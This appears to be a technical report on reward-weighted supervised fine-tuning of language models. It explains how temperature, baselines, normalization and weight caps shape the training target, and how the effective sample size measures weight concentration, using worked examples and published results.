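# Temperature, clipping and normalization of reward weights in weighted likelihood training

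## What does it mean to weight training examples by their reward?

Reward-weighted training improves a language model by supervised learning on scored examples. A developer collects responses to a set of prompts, and a scorer assigns each response a number, called its reward. The scorer may be a person, a program that checks answers, or a second model that predicts human ratings. Training then makes the responses more probable, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The method falls between supervised fine-tuning, which imitates a fixed set of examples and weights them all equally, and reinforcement learning, in which the model usually generates new responses throughout training and learns from their rewards.

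### The weighted loss and its gradient

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its token probabilities. The letter π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses outputs. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1. Training code uses the natural logarithm of this product, called the log-likelihood, which here is −2.30. A log-likelihood is never positive, and it rises towards zero as the response's probability approaches 1.

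Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average log-likelihood of the example responses. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as applying a uniform weight of 1 to every example's gradient. The weighted version replaces the 1 with a non-negative number w(x,y), the weight, computed from the reward:

loss = − average of w(x,y) · log π(y|x)

The weights need to be non-negative because a loss with a negative weight has no minimum. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHF in an SFT Way* that a negative weight trains the model to lower a response's log-likelihood, which has no lower bound. Training can then reduce the loss forever by making one bad response less and less likely.

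The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest as the parameters change, and training steps the opposite way. For the weighted loss it is

gradient = − average of w(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here ∇ log π(y|x) points in the direction of parameter change that most quickly makes response y more probable. Each example contributes its own gradient, and the weight changes only that gradient's length. A response with weight 2 has the same effect on the update as two copies of it with weight 1.

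The weights determine which distribution the model is trained toward. With plenty of data and a flexible enough model, the weighted loss reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities are proportional to μ(y|x) · w(x,y), where μ is the sampling policy, the model or data source that produced the responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) states this for the case where positive rewards serve as the weights, with ordinary SFT as the special case in which all those rewards equal 1.

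The weights also affect how noisy each step is. Each step uses a small random set of examples, and a different set would have given a somewhat different direction. With equal weights, the peculiarities of single examples largely average out. If two or three weights are much larger than the rest, the step is effectively an average over two or three examples, which the effective sample size measures. The overall scale of the weights also changes the size of the gradient. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward itself as the weight and gives the example of rewards that all lie between 9 and 10. The gradient is then about ten times as large as it would be if the same rewards were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, although the two problems look equivalent.

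The policy gradient, the standard gradient in reinforcement learning, has nearly the same form. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) points out that it also multiplies ∇ log π(y|x) by a reward, but averages over responses drawn from the current model, whereas SFT averages over a fixed collection. The policy gradient also allows negative weights, which can make poor responses less likely. Under exponential weighting, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) notes, training still pushes the model towards poor responses, only more weakly.

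### The exponential weight and its four settings

The usual formula for turning a reward r into a weight is

w = exp((r − b)/β)

With b = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a response with reward 0.8 gets weight exp(1.5), about 4.5, and one with reward 0.2 gets exp(−1.5), about 0.22. The formula aims at a particular distribution:

target(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to one. The b has disappeared because a number shared by all the responses to a prompt cancels against Z(x).

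This target has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from μ. The KL divergence of π from μ measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)), in nats if the logarithm is natural. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive this target by maximizing expected improvement under a limit on the divergence. Du and colleagues start from the equivalent objective, expected reward minus β times the divergence, and then fit the model to the solution with a weighted SFT loss.

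Four settings govern the weights in practice:

- The temperature β is the divisor in the exponent, and a low value favours the highest-reward responses (some papers use the inverse temperature, 1/β).
- The baseline b is a reference level, such as the mean reward for a prompt, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage.
- Normalization puts different examples on a common scale, either by standardization (subtracting the mean from rewards or advantages and dividing by their standard deviation before exponentiating) or by self-normalization (dividing the weights by their own sum, so that they add up to one).
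- The weight cap, ω_max, is the largest weight an example may have, and training code clips anything above it to that value.

Reward weights can be normalized over a group (several responses to one prompt) or over a batch (all the examples in one gradient step, usually from many prompts). The reward spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the rewards being compared.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines a temperature, a baseline, normalization and clipping in one algorithm. The current model generates several responses to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts their mean reward from each response's reward to get its advantage. It standardizes the advantages over the batch, divides them by the temperature and exponentiates the results to get the weights. It then multiplies each weight by a second factor, which keeps the model close to its starting point, and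 clips the product at a threshold.

### Eight responses to one prompt

Suppose a model has written eight responses to one prompt, with rewards 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.187. Three simple rules show the range of possible weightings. Equal weighting trains the model to imitate all eight responses equally. Filtered imitation gives equal weight to the responses whose reward passes a threshold, here 0.6, and discards the rest. Best-of-n imitation keeps only the highest-reward response out of n samples, here eight.

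The table gives each response's share of the total weight. We calculated these shares for this report, assuming that the sampling policy produces each of the eight responses with probability 1/8.

| Reward | Equal weights | Threshold at 0.6 | Best only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0 |
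| 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Average reward of the target | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence from μ (nats) | 0 | 0.98 | 2.08 |

Exponential weighting approaches the equal column when β is very large and the best-only column when β is very small. No temperature reproduces the threshold column, because a higher reward always gets a higher exponential weight. At a temperature of about 0.137, the exponential target has the same average reward as the threshold target, 0.70, but diverges less from μ, by 0.64 nats compared with 0.98 (own calculation, same assumption). It gives nearly half the total weight to the best response and about 15% to the five that the threshold discards. Using the raw reward as the weight, as Mukherjee and colleagues do in the simpler of their two methods, changes the distribution much less and would raise the average reward only to 0.57.

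### Why imitating successes raises expected reward

Filtering and fine-tuning can look like a crude substitute for reinforcement learning. Part of the case for it is a mathematical result, which Mukherjee and colleagues prove for any non-negative reward:

expected reward under π ≥ average over μ of r(x,y) · log π(y|x) + C

Because C does not depend on π, maximizing the weighted log-likelihood also maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward. In the proof, the ratio u = π(y|x)/μ(y|x) corrects for sampling the responses from μ instead of π, and the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u then replaces the ratio with a logarithm. The two sides are equal only at u = 1, so the bound is exact when the model matches the sampling policy and loosens as the model moves away from it.

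If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the right-hand side is, up to constants, the SFT objective on the successes alone. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that SFT on filtered data already optimizes a loose bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, state the same result without the constant. The bound still holds without the constant, but it is uninformative, because log-likelihoods are never positive. The right-hand side is therefore at most zero, and the expected reward is always at least zero.

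The eight responses show how loose the bound can become (own calculation, same assumption as before). If rewards of 0.6 and above count as successes, the sampling policy succeeds 37.5% of the time. A model that produces only the three successful responses, in equal proportion, always succeeds, but the bound guarantees a success rate of only 0.74. If only the best response counts as a success, a model that always produces it has a true success rate of 1, but the bound guarantees only 0.38.

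The link is closer when the successes come from the model being trained. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that the gradient of SFT on valid attempts then equals the policy gradient with 0/1 rewards, up to a factor equal to the share of attempts that succeeded. The same lemma applies with exponential weights, but it bounds the expected value of exp(r/β) rather than the expected reward. A few very high rewards can dominate that value when the temperature β is low.

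### From robot arms to language models

The method began in robotics with Peters and Schaal (2007), *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, which built on a framework that Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton published in 1997. The algorithm tried motor commands, weighted each one by its transformed reward divided by the sum of all the transformed rewards, and refitted the controller by weighted regression. The transformation was exponential, and the algorithm re-estimated its steepness, which acts as an inverse temperature, during learning. In a one-dimensional test, this adaptation made learning four times as fast as a fixed transformation did. A simulated arm with three joints learned to follow a figure of eight after about two hours of real-time training.

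*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) brought exponentiated rewards with a temperature to speech recognition and machine translation, but used them to sample altered versions of the correct output as extra training targets. Peng and colleagues then developed the robotics method into its modern form, advantage-weighted regression, which uses a learned baseline, a fixed temperature and a weight cap.

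Reward weighting was applied to language models shortly before the recent wave of papers. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried both reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression while training 124-million-parameter models from scratch, weighting single sentences or lines of code. Conditional training, which marks each passage as good or bad without changing its weight, gave the best overall trade-off between avoiding undesirable text and keeping general ability.

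Since 2025, several groups have used exponential weights in fine-tuning, but their other settings vary more. Du and colleagues divide each weight by an estimate of Z(x) computed from the batch. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) normalizes over the group, so each prompt's weights sum to one. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, train a 27-billion-parameter model to ask clarifying questions. They standardize rewards among the candidate questions at each point in a conversation, divide by β and exponentiate, with no weight cap in the loss. The trained model sought the missing information on more than 88% of vague queries. That result also depends on the rest of the pipeline, including a purpose-built reward and a stronger model that proposed the candidate questions, so we can't tell from it how much the choice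 of weights contributed.

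## How does the temperature decide which examples count?

The temperature β determines how strongly differences in reward affect the weights. Under the weight exp((r − b)/β), a response whose reward is higher by β gets about 2.7 times the weight. A difference of 0.69β doubles the weight, and a difference of 2.3β multiplies it by ten.

### Eight responses at four temperatures

The table applies exp((r − 0.5)/β) to the eight responses from the previous section (own calculation, again assuming the sampling policy produces each with probability 1/8).

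| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.11 | 1.40 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| 0.7 | 1.22 | 1.95 | 7.39 | 54.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.35 | 2.72 | 20.1 | 403 |
| Best response's share of the total | 17% | 28% | 61% | 86% |
| Average reward of the target | 0.535 | 0.610 | 0.735 | 0.784 |
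| KL divergence from μ (nats) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 1.61 |

At β = 1, the best response has less than twice the weight of the worst, and training differs little from SFT on all eight responses. At β = 0.05, the top two responses hold 98% of the weight. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the average reward by only 0.05, because high-reward responses already hold most of the weight, but it adds 0.67 nats of divergence.

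The table shows cases between the two limits from the previous section. Training becomes plain imitation of all the data at a very high β, and best-of-n imitation as β approaches zero, with responses that tie for the top sharing the weight equally. If the model being trained wrote the responses itself, plain imitation doesn't change it on average, because the pushes towards different responses cancel out.

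Some algorithms behave differently at high temperatures. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo et al., 2026) divides the exponential weights by their sum, multiplies by the number of responses and subtracts 1. Below-average weights then become negative, and all the weights approach zero as the temperature rises. A very high temperature therefore gives a very weak training signal, even when another model wrote the responses.

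### The temperature has the units of the reward

An exponent has to be a pure number, so β must be in the same units as the reward. The target maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the sampling policy, so it moves away from that policy until further divergence would add only β to the expected reward per nat.

How unequal the weights are therefore depends on the ratio σ/β, where σ is the reward spread, and not on the temperature β alone. Suppose the scorer reports the same eight judgements on a scale from 0 to 100, so that the rewards run from 20 to 80. A temperature of 10 then gives exactly the weights that 0.1 gave on the 0–1 scale. If a developer leaves β at 0.1, the best response gets about 10⁴³ times the weight of the runner-up. If the developer makes the opposite mistake and uses β = 10 on the 0–1 scores, the best response gets 12.9% of the weight, compared with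 12.5% under equal weighting (own calculation).

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, compares two sets of scores, (1, 0, −1) and (100, 0, −100). Both rank the responses identically, but at a temperature of 1 the first response gets about two thirds of the weight under the first set and essentially all of it under the second. Kaddour standardizes the scores within each group and keeps the temperature at 1, which is equivalent to using the raw scores with β = σ, the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt.

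The spread of rewards can also change within one dataset. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) fine-tuned language models to favour text to which a model already assigned high probability. The reward was in effect the text's log-likelihood, and a sampling-style temperature T entered the weight as β = T/(1 − T). A log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so its spread tends to grow with length, and the same T can give far more uneven weights on long passages than on short ones. For this reason, they suggest counting only a limited number of tokens ahead. They also clip the logarithm of the weights because the weights can become unstable when T is small.

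The effect of an error in the scores also depends on its size relative to the temperature. If the scorer had given the runner-up 0.8 instead of 0.7, its share of the weight would rise from 20% to 26% at β = 0.3, but from 12% to 49% at β = 0.05 (own calculation). Hernandez and colleagues give a bound for pass/fail rewards with added noise. If no score is off by more than δ, no normalized weight is off by more than a factor of exp(2δ/β). For δ = 0.05, this factor is 1.4 at β = 0.3 and 7.4 at β = 0.05.

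### One setting, many letters

It is easy to copy a temperature wrongly because papers use different notation. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward by β. *GIFT* (2026) and *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) multiply the reward by β, so in those papers a high β favours the best responses. The divisor is λ in *LAPO*, a 2022 method for learning robot control from recorded data, τ in *SoftmaxGRPO* and η in *Target Policy Optimization*. Other papers call it α.

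Hernandez and colleagues instead use β for the strength of a separate penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. The word "temperature" is also ambiguous, because it usually refers to how randomly a model picks tokens. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* lists a temperature of 0.9 for the model that generated the responses and 0.5 for the model being trained. The 0.5 appears to be the divisor in its weights. Since the method standardizes rewards within each group, 0.5 corresponds to β = σ/2, which would give the best of the eight responses 64% of the weight (own calculation).

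### What a lower temperature gains and costs

For normally distributed rewards, two short formulas give the effect of any temperature. Suppose that rewards under the sampling policy have mean m and standard deviation σ. Their density is proportional to exp(−(r − m)²/(2σ²)). Multiplying by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives

target density ∝ exp(−(r − m − σ²/β)² / (2σ²))

This is a normal distribution of the same width, centred σ²/β higher. The divergence between two normal distributions of equal width is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ². The weight depends on a response only through its reward, so the divergence between the two distributions of responses is the same as that between the two distributions of rewards. Hence

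gain in mean reward = σ²/β

KL divergence from μ = σ²/(2β²)

Halving the temperature doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. The next table compares the formulas with exact values for the eight responses, where σ = 0.187 (own calculation).

| Temperature | Gain, formula | Gain, eight responses | KL, formula | KL, eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2σ | 0.5σ | 0.48σ | 0.125 | 0.12 |
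| β = σ | 1σ | 0.86σ | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| β = σ/2 | 2σ | 1.29σ | 2 | 1.01 |

The formulas work well at mild temperatures, but their predictions are much too optimistic at low ones. Shu and colleagues note that, in general, as 1/β increases, the mean reward of the target rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards under that target. The formulas assume a normal distribution, for which this variance stays constant, so the predicted gain never levels off. With eight responses, the variance shrinks as one of them takes most of the weight, from 0.035 under equal weights to 0.010 at β = 0.1 and 0.002 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.1 the formula predicts a mean reward of 0.85, although the best of the eight scored 0.8. At β = 0.05 it predicts 1.2, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1.

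Weighting a finite sample cannot raise its average reward above the best reward in it. At β = σ/2, the normal target has its mean 2σ above the old mean, and half of its probability lies above that point. A single response from the sampling policy scores that high 2.3% of the time, so a group of eight includes at least one such response in only about 17% of cases. The best of eight normal draws is on average 1.42σ above the mean (own calculation), so the data usually cannot represent the target that the exponential formula describes.

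Shu and colleagues show that if the stored samples cover a fraction c of the target's probability, a policy restricted to them falls short of the best value of the objective by at least β·log(1/c). Collecting more samples helps, as does collecting new ones from the improved model, but training longer on the same samples does not. If a developer repeats the procedure K times at temperature β, sampling from the updated model each time, and each round fits its target exactly, the result is the same as a single step from the original model at β/K. For example, ten rounds at β = 1 produce a distribution as sharp as one round at β = 0.1. Anyone comparing temperatures across papers therefore needs to know the number of rounds as well as the reward scale. Later rounds also have better responses to train on, provided that the first model could produce them at all.

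### Pass/fail rewards

Many tasks for language models have only two rewards: 1 if a program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. There are then only two weights, and β sets the ratio between them, exp(1/β). If the sampling policy succeeds with probability p, Shu and colleagues give the target's success rate as

p·exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(1/β))

Weighting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). The table gives values from this formula for three starting success rates (own calculation).

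| Temperature | Weight ratio | From 50% | From 10% | From 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| β = 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| β = 0.2 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% | 60% |
| β = 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

With pass/fail rewards, training approaches filtered imitation as the temperature β falls, where failures get no weight and successes share it equally. If four of eight responses pass, the weight of each passing response approaches a quarter. Training therefore narrows to a single example only if just one response passes. Graded rewards lack this protection, because the top-scoring response eventually gets all the weight even if its lead is tiny.

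Lowering the temperature doesn't help when every response in a group is wrong. With a 1% success rate, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. All eight responses then have equal weights at every temperature, and if the algorithm divides weights by their group average, the model trains on eight wrong answers with a weight of 1 each. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* avoids this by accepting a group only if at least one response is correct.

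When weights add up to the same total for each prompt, the temperature also affects how strongly training acts on each prompt. Hernandez and colleagues calculate how strongly their update pushes up each prompt's success rate, p. At a high temperature the push is the same for every prompt. At a low temperature, and with large groups, it is proportional to 1/p. By their formula, a prompt with a 1% success rate gets 2.5 times the push of one with a 90% rate at a temperature of 1, and 90 times at 0.1. With groups of eight, the ratio levels off at about 6 because most groups for the hard prompt contain no correct answer to learn from (own calculation). A developer who lowers the temperature to favour correct answers may therefore also shift training towards harder prompts.

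The same arithmetic applies to single tokens. *GIFT* gives the next token of a demonstration a reward of 1 and every other token 0, then reweights the original model's probabilities using these rewards. As the temperature approaches zero, the target becomes the demonstrated token alone, which is ordinary SFT. A higher temperature leaves some probability on the alternatives. When the weights apply to whole responses, ordinary SFT is instead the high-temperature limit, because the starting distribution is then the data rather than the model.

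### Do results depend on it?

The appendix to *LAPO* reports that performance was sensitive to the temperature λ. If λ was too large, the trained controller stayed too close to the recorded behaviour, and if λ was too small, the weights could become very large and disrupt training. Because the right value differed between tasks, *LAPO* replaced the exponential weights with fixed weights of 0.9 for actions with a positive advantage and 0.1 for those with a negative advantage.

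This two-level scheme is the pass/fail case with "better than expected" as the pass mark, so changing the fixed weight is equivalent to changing the temperature. A weight of 0.5 treats all actions alike. Weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 give the two groups of actions the same relative weight as β = 1.18, 0.46 and 0.22 with 0/1 rewards. On 12 control tasks, scored so that a random controller gets 0 and an expert 100, the average was 64 at a weight of 0.5, 86 at 0.7, 91 at 0.9 and 85 at 0.99 (own averages and conversion). Each result comes from three training runs, and many of the confidence intervals are wide. The three higher weights clearly beat equal weighting on average, but their ranking is much less certain. The score on one large maze task fell from 201 to 147 between 0.9 and 0.99, while several others barely changed.

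Hernandez and colleagues ran the most detailed temperature sweep for language models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with 0/1 rewards and temperatures from 0.1 to 10. Before this training, the model solved 23% of the problems.

| Temperature | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| 0.3 | 74.6% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 | 74.4% | 75.0% |
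| 1.0 | 46.1% | 61.1% |
| 1.3 | 53.5% | 63.4% |
| 1.5 | 41.8% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 31.7% | 52.5% |

We'd expect the flat stretch up to 0.5 with pass/fail rewards. When half the responses are correct, the successes already have 88% of the weight at 0.5 and 97% at 0.3, so lowering the temperature further changes little. The sharp fall above 0.5 is less likely to apply to ordinary weighted SFT, because Hernandez and colleagues use the centred weights described earlier. These weights shrink at high temperatures, while the penalty for leaving the reference model stays equally strong. Accuracy also rises and falls irregularly above 1.0, so small differences between neighbouring settings probably mean little. On a second task, reaching a target number by combining four integers, the best temperature was 0.1 with groups of eight and 0.3 with groups of four. Several settings on this task produced abnormally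 long or short answers.

This sweep's rewards were all 0 or 1, so it could not show the main danger of a low temperature, which is that one response with a slightly higher score dominates. Studies with finer-grained weights find that an intermediate value works best, but none of them weights a language model's own responses. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) weights pairs of responses when training a model to predict people's preferences in seven countries. Average accuracy was 60.3% at β = 0.25, peaked at 63.8% at 1.1 and fell to 62.3% at 2. It stayed within half a point of the peak between 0.9 and 1.5. In *GDRO* (2026), which trains image generators, optimization became unstable and collapsed at a temperature of 0.025. A temperature of 0.05 worked best, and at higher temperatures the model learned too little from the high-reward images.

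Some of this sensitivity may come from the reward scale. *AWLS* (2026) trained robot controllers at inverse temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10. With advantages rescaled from 0 to 1, the success rate stayed between about 58% and 62%. With raw advantages, it was about 48% at best and dropped to 37% at an inverse temperature of 10.

The comparison that would matter most for weighted SFT, a sweep over the temperature β, is still missing. Shu and colleagues used one main temperature and list the sweep as future work. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on stored responses and scored 90.7% on GSM8K with exponential weights, against 89.2% with the raw reward as the weight. On the harder MATH benchmark, the scores were 62.0% and 58.4%. If the reward is 0 or 1, raw-reward weighting is filtered imitation, the zero-temperature limit, so these results are weak evidence that a temperature above zero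 can work better. But each score comes from a single run, and the exponential version also gave every prompt the same total weight, which could account for the difference.

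## How many examples are really doing the training?

A low temperature raises the average reward of the target by putting most of the weight on a few responses. The effective sample size (ESS) measures this concentration as the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as noisy as the weighted average.

### Where the formula comes from

Suppose that each example i contributes a number Zᵢ to the gradient, and that these contributions are independent and have the same variance, s². The plain average of m such numbers has variance s²/m. The weighted average is Σwᵢ·Zᵢ / Σwᵢ. Multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so the weighted average has variance

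s² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

Setting this equal to s²/m and solving for m gives

ESS = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) takes this derivation from a textbook by the statistician Art Owen. The formula gives an ESS of n when all n weights are equal and 1 when a single example has all the weight. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the ESS. If you draw two examples at random in proportion to their weights, the probability of getting the same one twice is 1/ESS.

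The table applies the formula to the eight responses from the earlier sections (own calculation). The noise is the standard deviation of the weighted average, relative to its value under equal weights.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 7.7 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Noise relative to equal weights | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.46 |
| Chance that two weighted draws coincide | 13% | 17% | 44% | 76% |

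At β = 0.1, a gradient computed from all eight responses is about as noisy as an unweighted average over two or three, though the developer still has to generate, score and process all eight.

### How much data a given gain needs

For normally distributed rewards, the ESS depends only on the ratio of the reward spread σ to the temperature β. In a large sample, the share of examples that count is

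ESS/n = (average of w)² / average of w²

If the rewards have mean m, the average of exp(r/β) is exp(m/β + σ²/(2β²)). Squaring a weight is the same as halving the temperature, so the average of w² is exp(2m/β + 2σ²/β²). Dividing the square of the first average by the second leaves

ESS/n = exp(−σ²/β²)

The previous section showed that the average reward rises by σ²/β. A gain of g standard deviations therefore requires β = σ/g, and each effective example then takes exp(g²) responses. The table lists this number of responses for four gains (own calculation).

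| Gain in average reward | Temperature | ESS as a share of n | Responses needed for an ESS of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 2σ | 78% | 1,280 |
| 1σ | σ | 37% | 2,720 |
| 2σ | σ/2 | 1.8% | 54,600 |
| 3σ | σ/3 | 0.01% | 8.1 million |

Small groups don't follow this formula at low temperatures. For the eight responses, the ESS is 80% of n at β = 2σ, 52% at β = σ and 27% at β = σ/2. At β = σ/2, the formula gives 1.8% of n, or 0.15 examples, but the ESS can never be less than 1. The sum of squared weights depends mostly on extremely high rewards, which a small sample almost never contains. The higher ESS in the small group therefore doesn't mean that its data are better.

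Several small steps need far less data than one large one. As the previous section explained, three rounds at β = σ can reach the same target as one round at β = σ/3. For an ESS of 1,000 in each round, the three rounds need about 2,720 responses each, or about 8,150 in total, while the single round needs 8.1 million (own calculation).

### The exp(KL) rule

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a less demanding rule. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, using weights to correct for the difference. Reward-weighted training does the same when it uses responses from the sampling policy μ to estimate the average log-likelihood under the exponential target. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, under a condition that often holds in large systems, about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient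 for an accurate estimate, where KL is the divergence of the target from μ. With far fewer samples, the average weight will probably be too low, because the sample lacks the responses that should carry most of the weight.

For normal rewards the divergence is g²/2, so the rule gives 1.6 samples for a gain of one standard deviation, 7.4 for two and 90 for three. The number of samples per effective example, exp(g²), is the square of these figures. It is larger because the variance includes the effect of rare extremes. The target is centred g standard deviations above the old mean, but the responses that contribute most to the sum of squared weights lie around 2g standard deviations above that mean. A sample that covers the target but contains none of these extremes usually gives a reasonable estimate. The variance is still large because an extreme response occasionally turns up and dominates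 the average.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the difference with coin tosses. Suppose each record is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and we want to estimate averages for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. We need about 3,700 records by the exp(KL) rule, or about 2.8 million if we insist on a small variance (own calculation from their formulas).

At the temperatures in the table, the rule is only a rough guide. It requires the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the target and its probability under μ to stay close to its mean, which is the KL divergence. For normal rewards, this log-ratio has mean g²/2 and standard deviation g. At g = 2, the range within one standard deviation of the mean corresponds to 1 to 55 samples, which includes the ESS figure of 55. The threshold becomes sharp only for much larger gains. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance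 sampling* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover this middle range, and gives an exact condition that does.

Both rules make distant targets impractical. By the exp(KL) rule, a target 10 nats from the sampling policy needs about 22,000 responses. If the developer only wants a good average over the dataset, this is the total across all prompts, and the 10 nats is the average divergence per prompt. Recovering the target for one particular prompt, using only responses to that prompt, takes about 22,000 of them. A network can need fewer because training on similar prompts also improves its answers to this one.

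### What the effective sample size leaves out

The formula uses only the weights. Elvira and colleagues stress that the accuracy of a weighted average also depends on what is being averaged, and that the same weights can work well for one quantity and very badly for another. In training, that quantity is the gradient. If the model already gives the best response a probability close to 1, that response's gradient is small, so the response has little effect on the update even if its weight is large.

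One of their suggested corrections multiplies each weight by the size of the quantity before applying the formula. If, at β = 0.1, the best of our eight responses has a gradient one tenth the size of the others, the corrected ESS is 3.2 instead of 2.3 (own calculation). The correction can also lower the ESS, for example when the top response is much longer than the rest and has a larger gradient.

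Near-duplicates cause an error in the other direction. If four high-scoring responses to a prompt differ by only a few words, the formula counts them as four examples, though they change the model in almost the same way. In an extreme case described by Elvira and colleagues, an algorithm redraws n examples in proportion to their weights and gives the copies equal weight, so the ESS is n even if all n are copies of one example.

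ESS can also be high when the sample contains none of the responses that matter. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct an example with N equally likely outcomes. The target gives one of them slightly more than half of its probability and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With a million outcomes and 1,000 samples, there is a 99.9% chance that the special outcome is missing. All the weights are then equal and the ESS is 1,000, the maximum, although the sample has missed half of the target. If the special outcome does appear, it has 99.9% of the weight and the ESS drops to about 1 (own calculation). Similarly, a group of eight wrong answers with pass/fail rewards has an ESS of 8, although none of the answers is worth imitating.

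Elvira and colleagues also compared the formula with the true loss of accuracy in simulations. When the target and the sampling distribution were normal with different means, the formula underestimated the loss at every sample size they tried, from 4 to 256, and the error grew with the distance between the means. When the two distributions had different widths, the formula sometimes overestimated the loss. A low ESS is a reliable sign that a few examples hold most of the weight, but it doesn't measure how inaccurate the gradient is.

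Other measures of concentration give somewhat different numbers. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend measuring the largest share of the weight held by one example, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest a threshold such as 0.01. The inverse of the largest share can serve as an alternative ESS. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) divides n by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalized weights and equal weights. For the eight responses at β = 0.1, the inverse of the largest share is 1.6, the standard formula gives 2.3 and the KL version gives 3.1 (own calculation).

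Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, tested several versions of the effective sample size (ESS) on simulated data. They estimated a new policy's reward from weighted records of an old one and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value. Ordinary intervals missed it too often in samples of up to about 10,000. Widening the intervals according to the ESS helped with every version. The best version multiplied each weight by the size of its reward and took the inverse of the largest product's share of the total. On average, its intervals reached 95% coverage with up to 60 times fewer samples than ordinary intervals needed.

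### Groups, batches and the whole dataset

An ESS means little unless we know which examples it was computed over. Within a group, it measures how many different answers to one prompt the model learns from. Within a batch, it determines how noisy a gradient step is. Over the whole dataset, it limits how much distinct material the model sees, however long training lasts.

These three numbers can differ widely. If a batch has 64 prompts with eight responses each, and every group has the same rewards as our example, then at β = 0.1 the ESS is 2.3 in each group but 147 across all 512 responses. The gradient step is fairly stable, even though the model learns little about the range of good answers to any one prompt.

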